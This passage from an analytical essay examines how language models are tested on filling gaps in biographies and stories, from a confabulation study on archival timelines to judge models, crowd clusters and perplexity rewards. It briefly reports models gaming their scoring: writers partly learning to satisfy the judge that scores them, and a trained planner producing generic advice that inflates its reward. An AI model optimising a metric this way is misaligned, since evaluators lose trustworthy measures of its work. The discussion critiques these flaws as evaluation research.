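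Sui and colleagues see this as a way to restore people whom archives left out. The work is slow because a scholar must go through dense records to stay faithful to the evidence. They hope models could help by proposing several candidates for each gap, which a scholar would then weigh. Finding the gaps is a separate and harder problem, which the experiment does not cover.

Hartman's method also requires "the refusal to fill in the gaps and provide closure", which conflicts with this plan. A program that writes a sentence for every blank does what Hartman declined to do for Venus. If the program offered several sentences for each blank, one could reasonably answer that a scholar would treat them as guesses and still decide what to leave blank, but the experiment asked each model for only one.

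### Searching the training data

To guard against answers recalled from training, the researchers used OLMo-2, a family of models whose training text is public, in their main experiment and searched that text for the archive's contents.

The archive, the Black Writing and Thought Collection, holds 20,686 documents from the early 1700s to modern times, including plays, fiction, speeches, letters and interviews. The researchers call it mostly unpublished in their introduction, but they write in their data description that much of the material had appeared in print. A sizable portion, such as interviews and trial transcripts, had not circulated widely.

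They split each document into sentences and looked for exact copies of every sentence in the whole of OLMo-2's training text. For a document d, the count is

matches(d) = sum over training documents x and sentences s in d of BM(x, s)

where BM(x, s) is 1 if sentence s appears in x and 0 if it does not. (The letters stand for Boyer–Moore, the search algorithm.) Documents with 100 or more matches counted as seen. The search flagged 4,499 documents, between 21% and 22% of the archive, and the researchers removed them all. These were long documents that held about half of the archive's text.

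The rule counts matches without regard to a document's length, so it is strict, as the researchers describe it, only for long documents. A long play might reach 100 matches through stock lines such as "Yes, sir." But if a 60-sentence letter appeared in full on one web page in the training text, it would produce only about 60 matches and pass as unseen. The documents that passed average about 1,900 tokens, so many were short enough to pass this way. A limit on the share of matching sentences would have caught such cases.

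To check the labels, the researchers gave OLMo-2 the first 20 sentences of 500 seen and 500 unseen documents and had it continue each one. They scored each continuation by the words it shared with the real text, giving rarer words more weight. The average similarity was 0.301 for seen documents and 0.278 for unseen ones. The difference is statistically significant but small. A randomly chosen seen document would score higher than a randomly chosen unseen one about 57.5% of the time. Memory would explain this, but it would also happen if the documents labeled as seen were more conventional and easier to continue.

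The training text might still cover a person in some other source, so the researchers also searched it for names. They started with the 10,000 most frequent names in the remaining documents, then kept those that occurred at most 50 times and in at least three documents. Of these, 322 appeared fewer than 100 times in the training text. Removing duplicates and people mentioned only in passing left 156 "hidden figures". The search counts strings of letters, so it would tend to exclude an obscure person who shared a name with many others. The limit also allows up to 99 mentions, which could include a short biography.

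### Turning documents into timelines

For each person, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model all the remaining documents that mentioned the person and told it to use nothing else. The model listed the events in order and gave each one a type (out of five), a one-sentence summary of at most 30 words, a supporting quotation and, where possible, a date. Half of the timelines had between four and nine events, and the median was six. The following invented timeline has one event of each type.

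| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Clara becomes a teacher at a school in Macon. | role |
| 1934 | Clara runs a night class with a local minister. | relational |
| 1938 | Clara moves to Detroit. | agentive |
| 1941 | Clara watches the police break up a housing protest. | observational |
| 1943 | Clara concludes that the courts will not help tenants. | cognitive |

Three experts in African American studies checked the timelines of 30 people. They judged 98.3% of the event summaries and 93.3% of the event types correct.

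The researchers measured how well the experts agreed with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all the labels are the same. Suppose two people check 100 summaries, each marks about 95% of them as correct, and they disagree on 6. Chance alone would produce disagreement on about 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%, so alpha is 1 − 6 / 9.5, or about 0.37, even though they agreed on 94. The experts' alpha was 0.791, so their agreement was well above chance.

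They were less satisfied with the timelines' coverage, judging that only 20 of the 30 (66.7%) contained the most significant events in the person's life. The other ten left out facts that a historian would consider central, so a model had to work without them. If it filled the blank with one of the missing events, it would get no credit unless that event happened to resemble the hidden one.

The researchers also ran two automatic checks. Revealing more of a hidden event's words brought answers closer to the original, and hiding two or three events in a row moved them further away. The researchers take this as a sign that the timelines are coherent, but it is weak evidence because revealing half of almost any sentence makes the other half easier to guess.

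### Hiding an event and marking the answer

In the paper's notation, the timeline of a person n with k events is a list of dates t and events e:

T(n) = ⟨(t₁, e₁), …, (t_k, e_k)⟩

To make an item, the researchers hide event number m but keep its date:

C(n, m) = mask(T(n), m) = ⟨(t₁, e₁), …, (t_m, blank), …, (t_k, e_k)⟩

If m is 3 in Clara's timeline, the model sees the other four events and has to write what happened in 1938. Its answer ê_m counts as correct if

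sim(ê_m, e_m) ≥ ε

where sim is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the reference answer, and ε is a fixed threshold. The embeddings come from a model called story-emb, which Hatzel and Biemann (2024), in *Story Embeddings*, designed to give similar vectors to different tellings of the same fictional story.

To choose the threshold, the researchers used the answers that OLMo-2-32B, the largest OLMo-2 model, wrote for the same 30 people. An undergraduate history student labelled each answer as similar to or different from the reference. The student was instructed to overlook small differences in detail but reject a different action, outcome or main actor, or a change of time or place that altered the event. The researchers then tried many thresholds and kept the one that best reproduced these labels, 73.13 on a scale where identical vectors score 100.

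They judged the fit by macro-F1. Precision is the share of answers above the threshold that the student also accepted, and recall is the share of the student's accepted answers that were above the threshold. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "similar" and the F1 for "different". The best threshold reached 0.805. If the labels were evenly split, the threshold's output would differ from the student's labels on about one answer in five.

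Errors of this size affect the scores. If the threshold accepted 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a model that wrote good answers for a share p of the items would score 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p). A model that never wrote a good answer would score 20%, one with p = 30% would score 38%, and one with p = 60% would score 56%. The threshold would therefore raise weak models' scores and lower strong models' scores, shrinking the 30-point gap between the last two models to 18 points.

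The true error rate is probably higher. The researchers measured the 0.805 on the same labels they had used to choose the threshold, which inflates it. Those labels came from one student and covered one model's answers to one prompt, but the researchers applied the threshold to every other model and prompt.

There are also doubts about story-emb itself. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems could pick which of two story summaries people judged closer to a third. Story-emb was right 63.25% of the time, and e5, the general-purpose model it was built on, was right 66.75%. The comparison is harsh on story-emb, because the organisers used it to choose the items and dropped those on which two language models agreed. People did not agree much on these difficult items either, with an alpha of only 0.33.

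Hatzel and colleagues also note that story-emb gives less weight to names than e5 does. This helps when comparing novels with different characters, but in a biography the names are often essential. "Clara moves to Chicago" might be counted as a match for "Clara moves to Detroit".

The experiment has no baseline for how often wrong events pass the threshold. The researchers could have measured this with events from elsewhere in the same timeline, or from another person's. Events from the same timeline would have been especially useful, because the history student noticed that OLMo-2-32B often repeated events from other dates.

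### Scores and dates

The results table covers 18 models, although the paper's discussion refers to 19. The researchers ran each model in 14 settings, using a plain prompt and six variants, each with and without a hint giving the hidden event's type. Part of the table is below, in per cent.

| Model | Plain prompt | Plain prompt with hint | Best of 14 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 24.7 | 29.2 | 33.0 |
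| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8 | 38.5 | 58.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 37.1 | 45.1 | 47.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 44.9 | 48.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.8 | 43.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.6 | 46.5 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 45.4 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5-chat | 51.0 | 55.5 | 59.7 |

Thirteen of the 18 models scored below 50% in every setting. GPT-5-chat scored above 50% in 12 of its 14 settings. The type hint raised the score in 107 of the 126 combinations of model and prompt, and added about four points on average with the plain prompt.

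GPT-5-chat's lead may come partly from training on some of the archive, but nobody outside OpenAI can search its training text to check. The researchers looked for such an advantage by comparing OLMo-2 with other models of similar general ability. They found no significant difference in average score, though this does not rule out an advantage. Llama-3.1-8B beat OLMo-2-7B in 12 of the 14 settings, and OLMo-2-7B's two wins both came with the same unusual prompt.

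The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest, GPT-5-chat, is from August 2025. The researchers did not have them reason step by step before answering, because earlier studies had found little benefit on narrative tasks. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well the reasoning models of 2026 would do.

In the closest newer experiment, *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), 20 open models wrote a missing passage in real narratives, given the text on both sides of the gap. Average scores ranged from 2.33 to 4.02, depending on the model and instructions. The texts and scoring differ from those of Sui and colleagues, so the results cannot be compared directly.

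### Do prompts that encourage hallucination help?

Averages over the 18 models in Sui and colleagues' results table give little support to their conclusion that explicitly steering models towards hallucination with prompts reliably improves performance.

| Prompt | What it adds | Average without hint | Average with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | nothing | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| Confabulation | a description of confabulation as the way to answer | 40.7% | 43.8% |
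| Null-Shot | an order to use a document that the model is not shown | 42.0% | 45.1% |
| Eccentric Automatic Prompts | the role of a historian on a mission, who should infer boldly | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| LLM Discussion | the role of a storytelling historian in a group discussion | 41.8% | 42.5% |
| HaluEval | an order to write a plausible but false answer | 24.1% | 28.0% |
| Human-Oriented Hallucination | a request for something clever, humorous or original | 40.1% | 44.1% |

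HaluEval, the prompt that asks most directly for hallucination, did worse than the plain prompt for every model, with and without the hint. This is expected, since a model that follows the prompt is supposed to give false answers. One model, Phi-4, often refused to answer. More surprisingly, about a quarter of the deliberately false answers still passed on average. A model could follow the instruction by changing a name or a place in its best guess, and the result might still be close enough to the reference to pass. This is another reason to suspect that the threshold is lenient.

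Null-Shot was the only variant that beat the plain prompt on average both with the hint (by 0.7 points) and without it (by 1.6 points). It helped 14 of the 18 models in each case, so the gain is probably real. But the prompt gives the title, collection and year of an actual document from the archive, and a title can reveal a person's profession or the occasion of an event. The improvement may come from this extra information.

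Models responded very differently to the same prompt. Every variant except HaluEval helped GPT-5-chat, but only Null-Shot helped OLMo-2-32B when there was no hint. The "historian on a mission" prompt raised OLMo-2-7B's score from 38.5% to 58.8% with the hint, and lowered OLMo-2-32B's from 48.4% to 34.3%. It also made both Gemma 2 models write unparseable text, which explains the prompt's low average.

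The smaller OLMo-2 model is unlikely to have known so much more about these lives than the larger one. The prompt may have led it to write in a style that story-emb places close to the reference answers. Checking this would require reading the smaller model's answers, but the student labelled only OLMo-2-32B's answers to the plain prompt.

### Easy and hard events

The models did best on role events, which resemble entries in a directory, and worst on cognitive events, which describe what people thought. Averaged over all models, with and without the hint, accuracy was 44.8% for role events, 41.4% for relational, 37.8% for agentive, 36.2% for observational and 24.9% for cognitive events. The hint added 5.1 points for role events but only 1.1 for cognitive events.

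Sui and colleagues suggest that beliefs and changes of opinion are hard to reconstruct because the surrounding events give little evidence of them. The scoring may also make appointments look easier to reconstruct than they are. Sentences about appointments tend to have the same form, and a scorer that gives little weight to names could accept an answer with the wrong job and institution. The ranking is discouraging for Hartman's purposes because the records of slavery omit what enslaved people thought and said.

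Accuracy also fell over the course of the timeline, from 45.0% for events at the beginning to 38.1% in the middle and 33.7% at the end. The drop was smaller for OLMo-2 than for the other models, and the researchers suggest that the others may remember early biographical facts from their training. A simpler possible explanation is that late events more often lack a date to help the model, because o3 was instructed to put an undated event at the end of the timeline if it could not infer where the event belonged.

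More context did not make the task easier. Without the hint, accuracy was 41.4% for the shortest quarter of timelines, 45.6% for the next quarter and 34.3% for the longest. The researchers attribute the decline to the difficulty of long timelines, but ten or fifteen short sentences are a short text for a language model. O3 had to produce at least one event for every significant mention of a person, so longer timelines probably contain more incidental events that nobody could guess. Accuracy rose with the length of the hidden event's description, from 33.4% for the shortest quarter to 46.6% for the longest.

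The models tended to fail on the same items. Only 2.2% of the events were predicted correctly by every model, while 38.5% were missed by at least 15. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of events both models missed divided by the number that at least one missed. It was usually between 0.6 and 0.7. If two models each missed 60% of the events independently, both would miss 36% and at least one would miss 84%, giving an index of 0.43, so the overlap is well above chance. Some of the shared failures may show a common weakness in the models, but others are probably events that the rest of the timeline doesn't suggest.

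### One recorded event as the standard

The researchers say they want to offer scholars several possibilities that the evidence allows, but the plain prompt asks for "the exact missing event summary" in one sentence. In the main experiment, the models also gave their most probable answer. Repeating part of the experiment with random sampling lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2.3 points on average, but the researchers still compared each answer with the one event on record.

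The score therefore rejects nearly every other event that would fit the blank, such as Clara marrying in 1938. It also does not check whether an answer agrees with the rest of the timeline, so an answer that resembles the reference can pass even if it contradicts the event before it. The researchers say they want "evidence-bounded" answers, but they do not measure this property.

A defender of the design could reply that people can check only recorded events. If a model could not recover those, there would be little reason to trust its suggestions about unrecorded ones. The test is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement, but a score of 50% does not mean that half of a model's suggestions for real gaps would be good. Sui and colleagues describe their work as preliminary. The history student complained that scoring answers as 0 or 1 punished those with a single wrong detail, and the researchers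 plan to try a graded scale.

Other researchers treat the same behaviour as an error. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) adopts the term "confabulation" but compares scenes from a model-written autobiography with independent documents about the person it describes. An invented scene counts against the model, however well it fits the life. The two projects value invention very differently, but both penalise it when it departs from the record.

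The harder objection follows from Sui and colleagues' own warning that historians who treat what survives as a measure of truth repeat the omissions of the people who kept the records. o3 found every hidden event in their test in a document, so all of those events had survived. The events that an archive lost are likely to be of a different kind, more often private or about people whom the record-keepers thought unimportant. Tuning a model to this score would make it better at producing the kinds of events that archives keep.

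The choice of people has the same limit. Everyone in the test appears in at least three documents, and o3 could assemble a series of events for each of them. Venus could not have been included, because a name and an illness are too little to build a timeline and hide one of its events.

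## Judging plausible answers that cannot be checked

Sui and colleagues could score their models' answers because every blank in their test hid a recorded event. A historian who uses a model to fill a real gap in the record has nothing to compare the answer with. Researchers have tried several ways to score such answers without relying on a single recorded event, and each gives higher scores for a different property.

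### Four properties of an answer

An answer matches the source if it describes the event that the text reports. It is true if the event it describes happened, whether or not anyone wrote it down. It is consistent with the context if nothing in the rest of the story rules it out. It is typical if people would expect it in that kind of situation.

Clara, the teacher in the invented timeline, moved to Detroit in 1938. Suppose the tester hides the move, and a parish register outside the archive shows that she also married that year.

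| Answer for 1938 | Matches the source | True | Consistent | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara moves to Detroit. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Clara marries. | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Clara moves to Chicago. | no | no | yes | yes |
| Clara joins a circus. | no | no | yes | no |
| Clara dies of pneumonia. | no | no | no, she is alive in 1941 | yes |

Without the register, nobody could tell that the marriage happened and the move to Chicago didn't. True events can also be untypical, such as White testifying that the pistol went off by accident. In fiction, truth and matching the source are nearly the same thing, because her author decided everything that happened to Lena after her phone call.

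The table below sets out which property each scoring method mainly detects and the mistakes it tends to make.

| Method | Mainly detects | Wrongly rejects | Wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | match with the source | paraphrases and other good answers | almost nothing |
| Word overlap, such as BLEU | match with the source | paraphrases | contradictions in similar words |
| Embedding threshold | match with the source | other events that fit | a wrong name, place or outcome |
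| Many human answers | typicality | unusual events that happened | common events that did not happen |
| Human plausibility ratings | typicality and consistency | surprising events that happened | likely events that did not happen |
| Judge model with stated constraints | consistency | good answers the constraints did not foresee | answers in a style the judge favours |
| Probability of the true text | match with the source | a good plan for a different story | hints that would help with any text |
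| Waiting for the outcome | truth | a sound forecast that fails | a lucky guess |
| Checking for contradictions | consistency | very little | vague answers |

### Many reference answers instead of one

A tester can measure typicality by asking many people to fill the same blank. *ProtoQA* (Boratko, Li and colleagues, 2020) takes this idea from the American game show Family Feud, whose contestants guess what 100 people said in a survey. Its questions concern ordinary situations, such as what people do before they leave for work. The researchers wrote 154 new questions for testing and had 100 American crowd workers answer each one.

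Two experts then grouped answers with the same meaning into clusters. When asked about leaving for work, 43 people mentioned washing, 30 mentioned breakfast, and the rest formed small clusters such as locking the door or saying goodbye. A system submits a ranked list of answers. Each answer earns points equal to the size of its cluster, but each cluster counts only once. The score is a percentage of the best possible total for that number of answers. With two answers, "take a shower" and "eat breakfast" score 73/73, or 100%, while "take a shower" and "have a bath" score 43/73, or 59%, because both belong to the washing cluster.

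Software has to decide which cluster a new answer belongs to, and this choice greatly affects the scores. Boratko and colleagues measured the precision and recall of three methods against human assignments. The last three columns give the score for a single answer.

| Matching method | Precision | Recall | Program that searches Reddit posts | GPT-2 trained on the game show | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
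| Exact wording | 1.00 | 0.47 | 2.1% | 29.4% | 78.4% |
| Synonyms from a dictionary | 1.00 | 0.58 | 3.4% | 36.4% | 78.4% |
| Embeddings | 0.76 | 0.66 | 49.1% | 55.0% | 81.2% |

Scoring with embeddings raised the weakest program's score from 3.4% to 49.1% but raised people's scores by less than three points. Much of the program's gain must come from wrong answers that were mistakenly matched to a cluster, and the researchers recommended the synonym method. The threshold in *Critical Confabulation* may inflate the scores of weak models in the same way.

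Collecting many human answers would solve the problem of the taxi in Lena's story, because some people would surely suggest a taxi. Boratko and colleagues paid five cents an answer, so 100 answers to each of the 740 items in the original narrative cloze would cost a manageable $3,700, plus the work of sorting them. However, the clusters would contain only what people expect. Hardly anyone would propose White's testimony, and crowd workers today are poor guides to what a teacher in Macon was likely to do in 1938.

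Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, went further and compared whole distributions of answers. Their items are short sentences with something left unsaid, such as why someone is putting cheese on a pizza. They collected 100 human answers per item, sampled many answers from a model, and counted how many of each fell in every cluster. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge:

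D = sum over clusters x of H(x) × log [ H(x) / M(x) ]

H(x) is the share of human answers in cluster x, and M(x) is the share of the model's answers in that cluster. The researchers add one imaginary answer to every cluster so that no share is zero.

Suppose 70 of 100 people say Lena's brother drove her home, 20 say he paid for a taxi and 10 say he sent a friend. A model that gives these answers 60, 30 and 10 times has a divergence of 0.03, using natural logarithms. A model that answers "drove her home" all 100 times has a divergence of 0.63. The second model gives the source's answer every time, but it scores far worse because it never gives the alternatives.

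On 46 test items, GPT-4 had a divergence of 0.66 and GPT-3.5 had 0.67, while a new group of people had 0.06. These models date from 2023, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. The scoring method is more durable than these results. On items whose answers the researchers had also sorted by hand, the automatic divergence had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the divergence from hand sorting, compared with 0.25 for the ranked-list score of *ProtoQA*.

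### Rating degrees of plausibility

People can also rate an answer directly, as they did for Pichotta and Mooney's programs, though they may give a real event a low rating because it is surprising. Raters disagree most about answers that are neither obvious nor absurd.

In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) studied this middle range. They wanted sentences that differ in plausibility but in as little else as possible, for use in psychology experiments. Their program starts from a verb, has a language model invent a scene, and then changes only the person who acts. For "catch", someone catches a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field. Eight student researchers in psycholinguistics rated 30 such sets of four sentences, 960 ratings in all, from 1 (clearly plausible) to 4 (clearly implausible).

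| Person in the example | Intended level | Average rating over all 30 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Goalie | clearly plausible | 1.21 |
| Referee | somewhat plausible | 1.89 |
| Hockey player | somewhat implausible | 2.58 |
| Ballerina | clearly implausible | 3.86 |

The raters ordered the four levels as intended, but rated the "somewhat implausible" sentences about midway between the two middle labels. Ratings of these sentences also varied the most.

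Baghel and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pairs of human raters had an average kappa of 0.529, which would mean they chose the same label about 65% of the time if they used the four labels equally often. GPT-5.1 had a kappa of 0.530 with the same people, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. Of the six models tested as judges, only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 met the researchers' standard for replacing a human rater. The best judge labelled only 57% of the "somewhat implausible" sentences correctly.

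The study also had models write the sentences and revise them after criticism from a judge. With GPT-5.1 as both writer and judge, the share of sets that passed every check rose from 28.3% to 75.0%. Baghel and colleagues treat this as strong evidence for revision. But when a different model, Qwen3-30B, judged the same sets, the share fell from 51.7% to 41.7%. For sets by Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose only from 51.7% to 56.4%. Qwen3-30B agreed less well with people, so its scores are not decisive. Still, the large gain appears only when the same judge supplies both the criticism and the scores, which suggests that the writers partly learned to satisfy that judge.

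### Judge models on stories

A judge model costs far less than a panel of raters and can read the whole context, but its agreement with people depends heavily on the question. For *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), researchers labelled 100 stories for features such as genre, tone and completeness. People agreed with each other 91.6% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time. This slightly favours the judge, because the researchers compared it with the combined human verdict, which is steadier than any one person's. Judge models can also favour an answer because of its position in the list or its length, according to the same paper.

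Judges have done much worse when asked how good a story is. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a judge compared 60 pairs of stories, each with one story by a model that reasons before it writes. The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 pairs (98.3%), while people preferred it 55.2% of the time. The judge also tended to give higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences, with a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and score across 120 stories. The same kind of judge had agreed well with people on older stories, so a tester cannot assume that a judge that agrees with people on one generation of models will do so on the next.

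In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and machine stories on eleven aspects of creativity, and the two groups of stories differed significantly on only two. A judge model favoured the machine stories on all eleven and gave every one of them full marks on several aspects, including originality. This bias matters even more for the narrative cloze, where the reference answer usually comes from a person, because a judge with this bias could prefer a model's invention to the event that happened.

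Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's habits. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, had three models score 72 interactive stories by nine models, two of which were also judges. GPT-5.4-mini was the strictest judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro the most lenient. Twelve people who tried the systems agreed with the judges on the top two but ranked the middle ones differently. Combining judges does not remove a bias they share, and language models may share biases because most of them learn from similar text.

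Some of the disagreement may be impossible to resolve. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, points out that any evaluator of creative writing, human or model, is reliable only to the extent that readers agree, and readers sometimes disagree.

### QUIET: interlocking blanks and stated constraints

Zou and Xu (2026), in *QUIET*, tried to avoid questions of taste by telling the judge exactly what each answer must achieve. They describe a test with 10 to 20 blanks per story, each with a stated constraint, in which early answers limit later ones. The version they ran uses one unpublished Chinese mystery story with 36 blanks in seven groups, which share 20 constraints.

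The story opens with a narrator whose brain is abnormal. The first seven blanks are for the main symptom, the narrator's job, and an object the narrator must always carry. The symptom must cause pain, and the job must depend on the symptom and be one that ordinary people could not do. A later group of blanks must include a good reason why the narrator doesn't use a phone, and the object must fit in a coat pocket. If the symptom is, for example, that the narrator cannot tell men from women, everything that follows has to be consistent with it. A model is given the whole story and fills all the blanks at once.

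Zou and Xu want answers that are both right and unexpected, so they give each group of blanks the score

score = satisfaction × (1 + surprise)

Both quantities run from 0 to 1, so a group can earn up to 2 points and the whole story up to 14. An answer that fails its constraints scores 0, however original it is. A correct but ordinary answer keeps its satisfaction score, and a surprising one can earn up to twice that.

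Three judge models mark how well an answer satisfies each constraint, from 0 to 5. A judge may give at most 1 if the answer breaks an explicit requirement. The satisfaction score is the average mark divided by 5. To measure surprise, the researchers embed the answers of all the tested models and average the vectors for each blank. An answer's surprise is its distance from that average (one minus the cosine similarity), divided by the largest such distance for that blank.

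In the first group, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a satisfaction of 0.92 and a surprise of 0.47, for a score of 0.92 × 1.47 = 1.35. GLM-5.1 met the constraints less well, with a satisfaction of 0.83, but its surprise of 0.751 gave it a higher score of 0.83 × 1.751 = 1.45.

| Model | Average satisfaction | Average surprise | Total out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.763 | 0.643 | 8.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.706 | 0.697 | 8.44 |
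| GLM-5.1 | 0.677 | 0.771 | 8.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.757 | 0.589 | 8.38 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.693 | 0.689 | 8.18 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.691 | 0.679 | 8.11 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.726 | 0.584 | 8.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.686 | 0.687 | 8.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 0.684 | 0.607 | 7.67 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.649 | 0.679 | 7.62 |
| ERNIE-5.1 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 7.46 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.538 | 0.720 | 6.44 |

The test clearly separates GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model, from the other eleven. Those eleven score within 1.23 points of each other, and because the test used only one story, their order could easily change with a different one.

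GPT-3.5-turbo also has the second-highest surprise. Zou and Xu acknowledge that an old model differs from newer ones for reasons unrelated to creativity, and that the surprise scores depend on which models they include. Dividing by the largest distance is also a problem, because the model furthest from the average would get a surprise of 1 even if all twelve models gave almost the same answer to a blank.

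### How objective is the score?

Zou and Xu call the satisfaction score an objective logical judgment. If so, the three judges should mostly agree. But over 240 marks (20 constraints for each of 12 models), Krippendorff's alpha was 0.270, meaning the judges disagreed 73% as much as would be expected by chance.

The researchers suspected that their scale was the cause. They had the judges mark the same answers again using only three possible marks (0, 0.5 and 1), and alpha was 0.273. They concluded that the judges apply different standards to the same constraint, and that adjusting the scale won't fix this.

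Alpha does exaggerate the problem in two ways. If one judge is always a point stricter than another, alpha falls, but the ranking of models stays the same. Alpha also tends to be low when the answers are of similar quality, as most of these probably were. Averaging helps too. If 0.27 is the reliability of a single judge, the usual formula for the average of three judges gives

3 × 0.27 / (1 + 2 × 0.27) = 0.53

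A model's total draws on 20 constraints, so it should be steadier than any single mark. The figure is therefore compatible with a rough ranking of models, but it contradicts the claim that logic settles whether an answer meets a constraint and that competent readers would agree.

The marking scheme reintroduces taste, because a judge gives 4 to an answer that fully meets the constraint and 5 only if the answer is also elegant. A plainly worded answer that does everything required therefore gets a satisfaction of 0.8. Many constraints also require judgment, such as deciding whether something is unbearable for ordinary people.

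The choice of judges is another weakness. Two of the three judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, also took the test, and the third is an earlier relative of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the highest satisfaction scores. They may be good at the task, but GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and other studies have found that judges favour machine-written text. Excluding each judge's marks for its own answers and its relatives' answers would show how much of their lead remains.

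Zou and Xu also checked 14 variants of the scoring, and GPT-3.5-turbo came last in all of them. This shows that the formula matters little, but not that the judges were right. They acknowledge the low agreement and plan to give the judges examples already marked by human experts and to break the constraints into 56 smaller yes-or-no questions. The examples seem more likely to help, since three judges with different standards could disagree about small questions too.

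Before designing the scoring, Zou and Xu gave the same story to 135 members of a literary community. Of these, 100 gave up partway, often because their early answers had left them stuck. Another 31 finished with obvious choices, such as a detective with amnesia, and four gave answers good enough to shortlist. Every model filled every blank, which Zou and Xu take as a sign that models don't know when to stop. But the prompt told the models to output a complete story, while the volunteers could quit at any time. Nobody scored the human answers the way the models' answers were scored, so there is no human total to compare with 8.69.

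QUIET can accept several answers to one blank, unlike a test with a single reference answer. It also gives extra credit for unusual answers, whereas the usual approach favors typical ones. That suits a test of creativity, but a historian filling a gap would usually want the more likely event. The constraints come from someone with a particular solution in mind, so a good answer that resolves the story differently may fail.

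### Scoring by the probability of the true text

A tester who distrusts judges can use the original text without asking the system to reproduce it. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a model to plan the next chapter of a novel. The model reads a summary of the story so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a brief synopsis of the next, and writes a detailed plan. A separate language model, which stays fixed, then measures how probable the real next chapter is with and without the plan. The score is the percentage by which the plan lowers perplexity:

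I = [1 − PPL(chapter | story, plan) / PPL(chapter | story)] × 100

If the perplexity of the real chapter is 20 without the plan and 19.6 with it, the improvement is 2%. Over a chapter of 2,000 word pieces, that makes the real chapter more than 10¹⁷ times as probable. In training, Gurung and Lapata gave full reward for an improvement of at least 2%, 0.9 for 1% to 2%, 0.5 for 0.05% to 1%, and nothing below that.

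The method doesn't compare the plan's wording with the chapter's, so a paraphrase does as well as the original. It also gives partial credit to partly correct plans. Creative writers compared chapters written from the trained model's plans with chapters written without a plan, and the estimated chance that they would prefer the chapters written from plans was 76.5%. But each comparison rested on only 20 judgments. Over 60 judgments, the correlation between the improvement score and the writers' preferences was 0.33, so a higher score is only a modest sign of a better chapter.

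A plan can also score well without containing any specific event. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, found that training on this score led the model to write generic advice, such as that the chapter should be interesting. They therefore measured how much the same plan improves a random chapter from another book, multiplied that by a constant, and subtracted the result from the score. With a constant of 1, a plan that improves the right chapter by 1.2% and the random one by 1.0% scores only 0.2. PMI similarly discounts common events such as "said".

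One could adapt the method to the narrative cloze by inserting the system's answer and measuring how probable the text after the gap becomes. In Lena's story, both the lift and the taxi should raise the probability that she thanks her brother for getting her home, and being left stranded should lower it. The score would reflect consistency with the later text more than a match with the hidden event. It would be weak for gaps whose answers have little effect on what follows. It would also depend on how well the fixed model predicts which events follow from others.

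### Questions that the future will answer

An event that has not happened yet cannot be in a model's training data, and a tester can check the model's prediction later. Researchers have therefore built large sets of forecasting questions with free-text answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes OpenForesight, a set of about 50,000 questions. One language model wrote them from news articles, and another removed wording that gave away the answer. One question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister on a given date in July 2025. The researchers trained on news up to April 2025 and tested on events from May to August.

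Such tests must be updated constantly because models keep learning from newer text. *AlphaBet* (2026) generated 52,183 training questions in the same style, with answers that became known between August 2025 and February 2026. *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting* (2026) re-split an existing set of questions by its model's knowledge cutoff date.

This is the only method here that tests truth directly, but the system is given only what came before the event, so the test is closer to choosing the next event than to filling a gap in the middle. A question about who will become prime minister also states the kind of event, which a narrative cloze leaves open. A judge model still has to match the answer to the outcome, but deciding whether two names refer to the same person is much easier than rating a story. The events come from the news, so the test covers only what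 reporters chose to cover. The method also doesn't help with Clara, because her life is over and nobody will report on her missing years.

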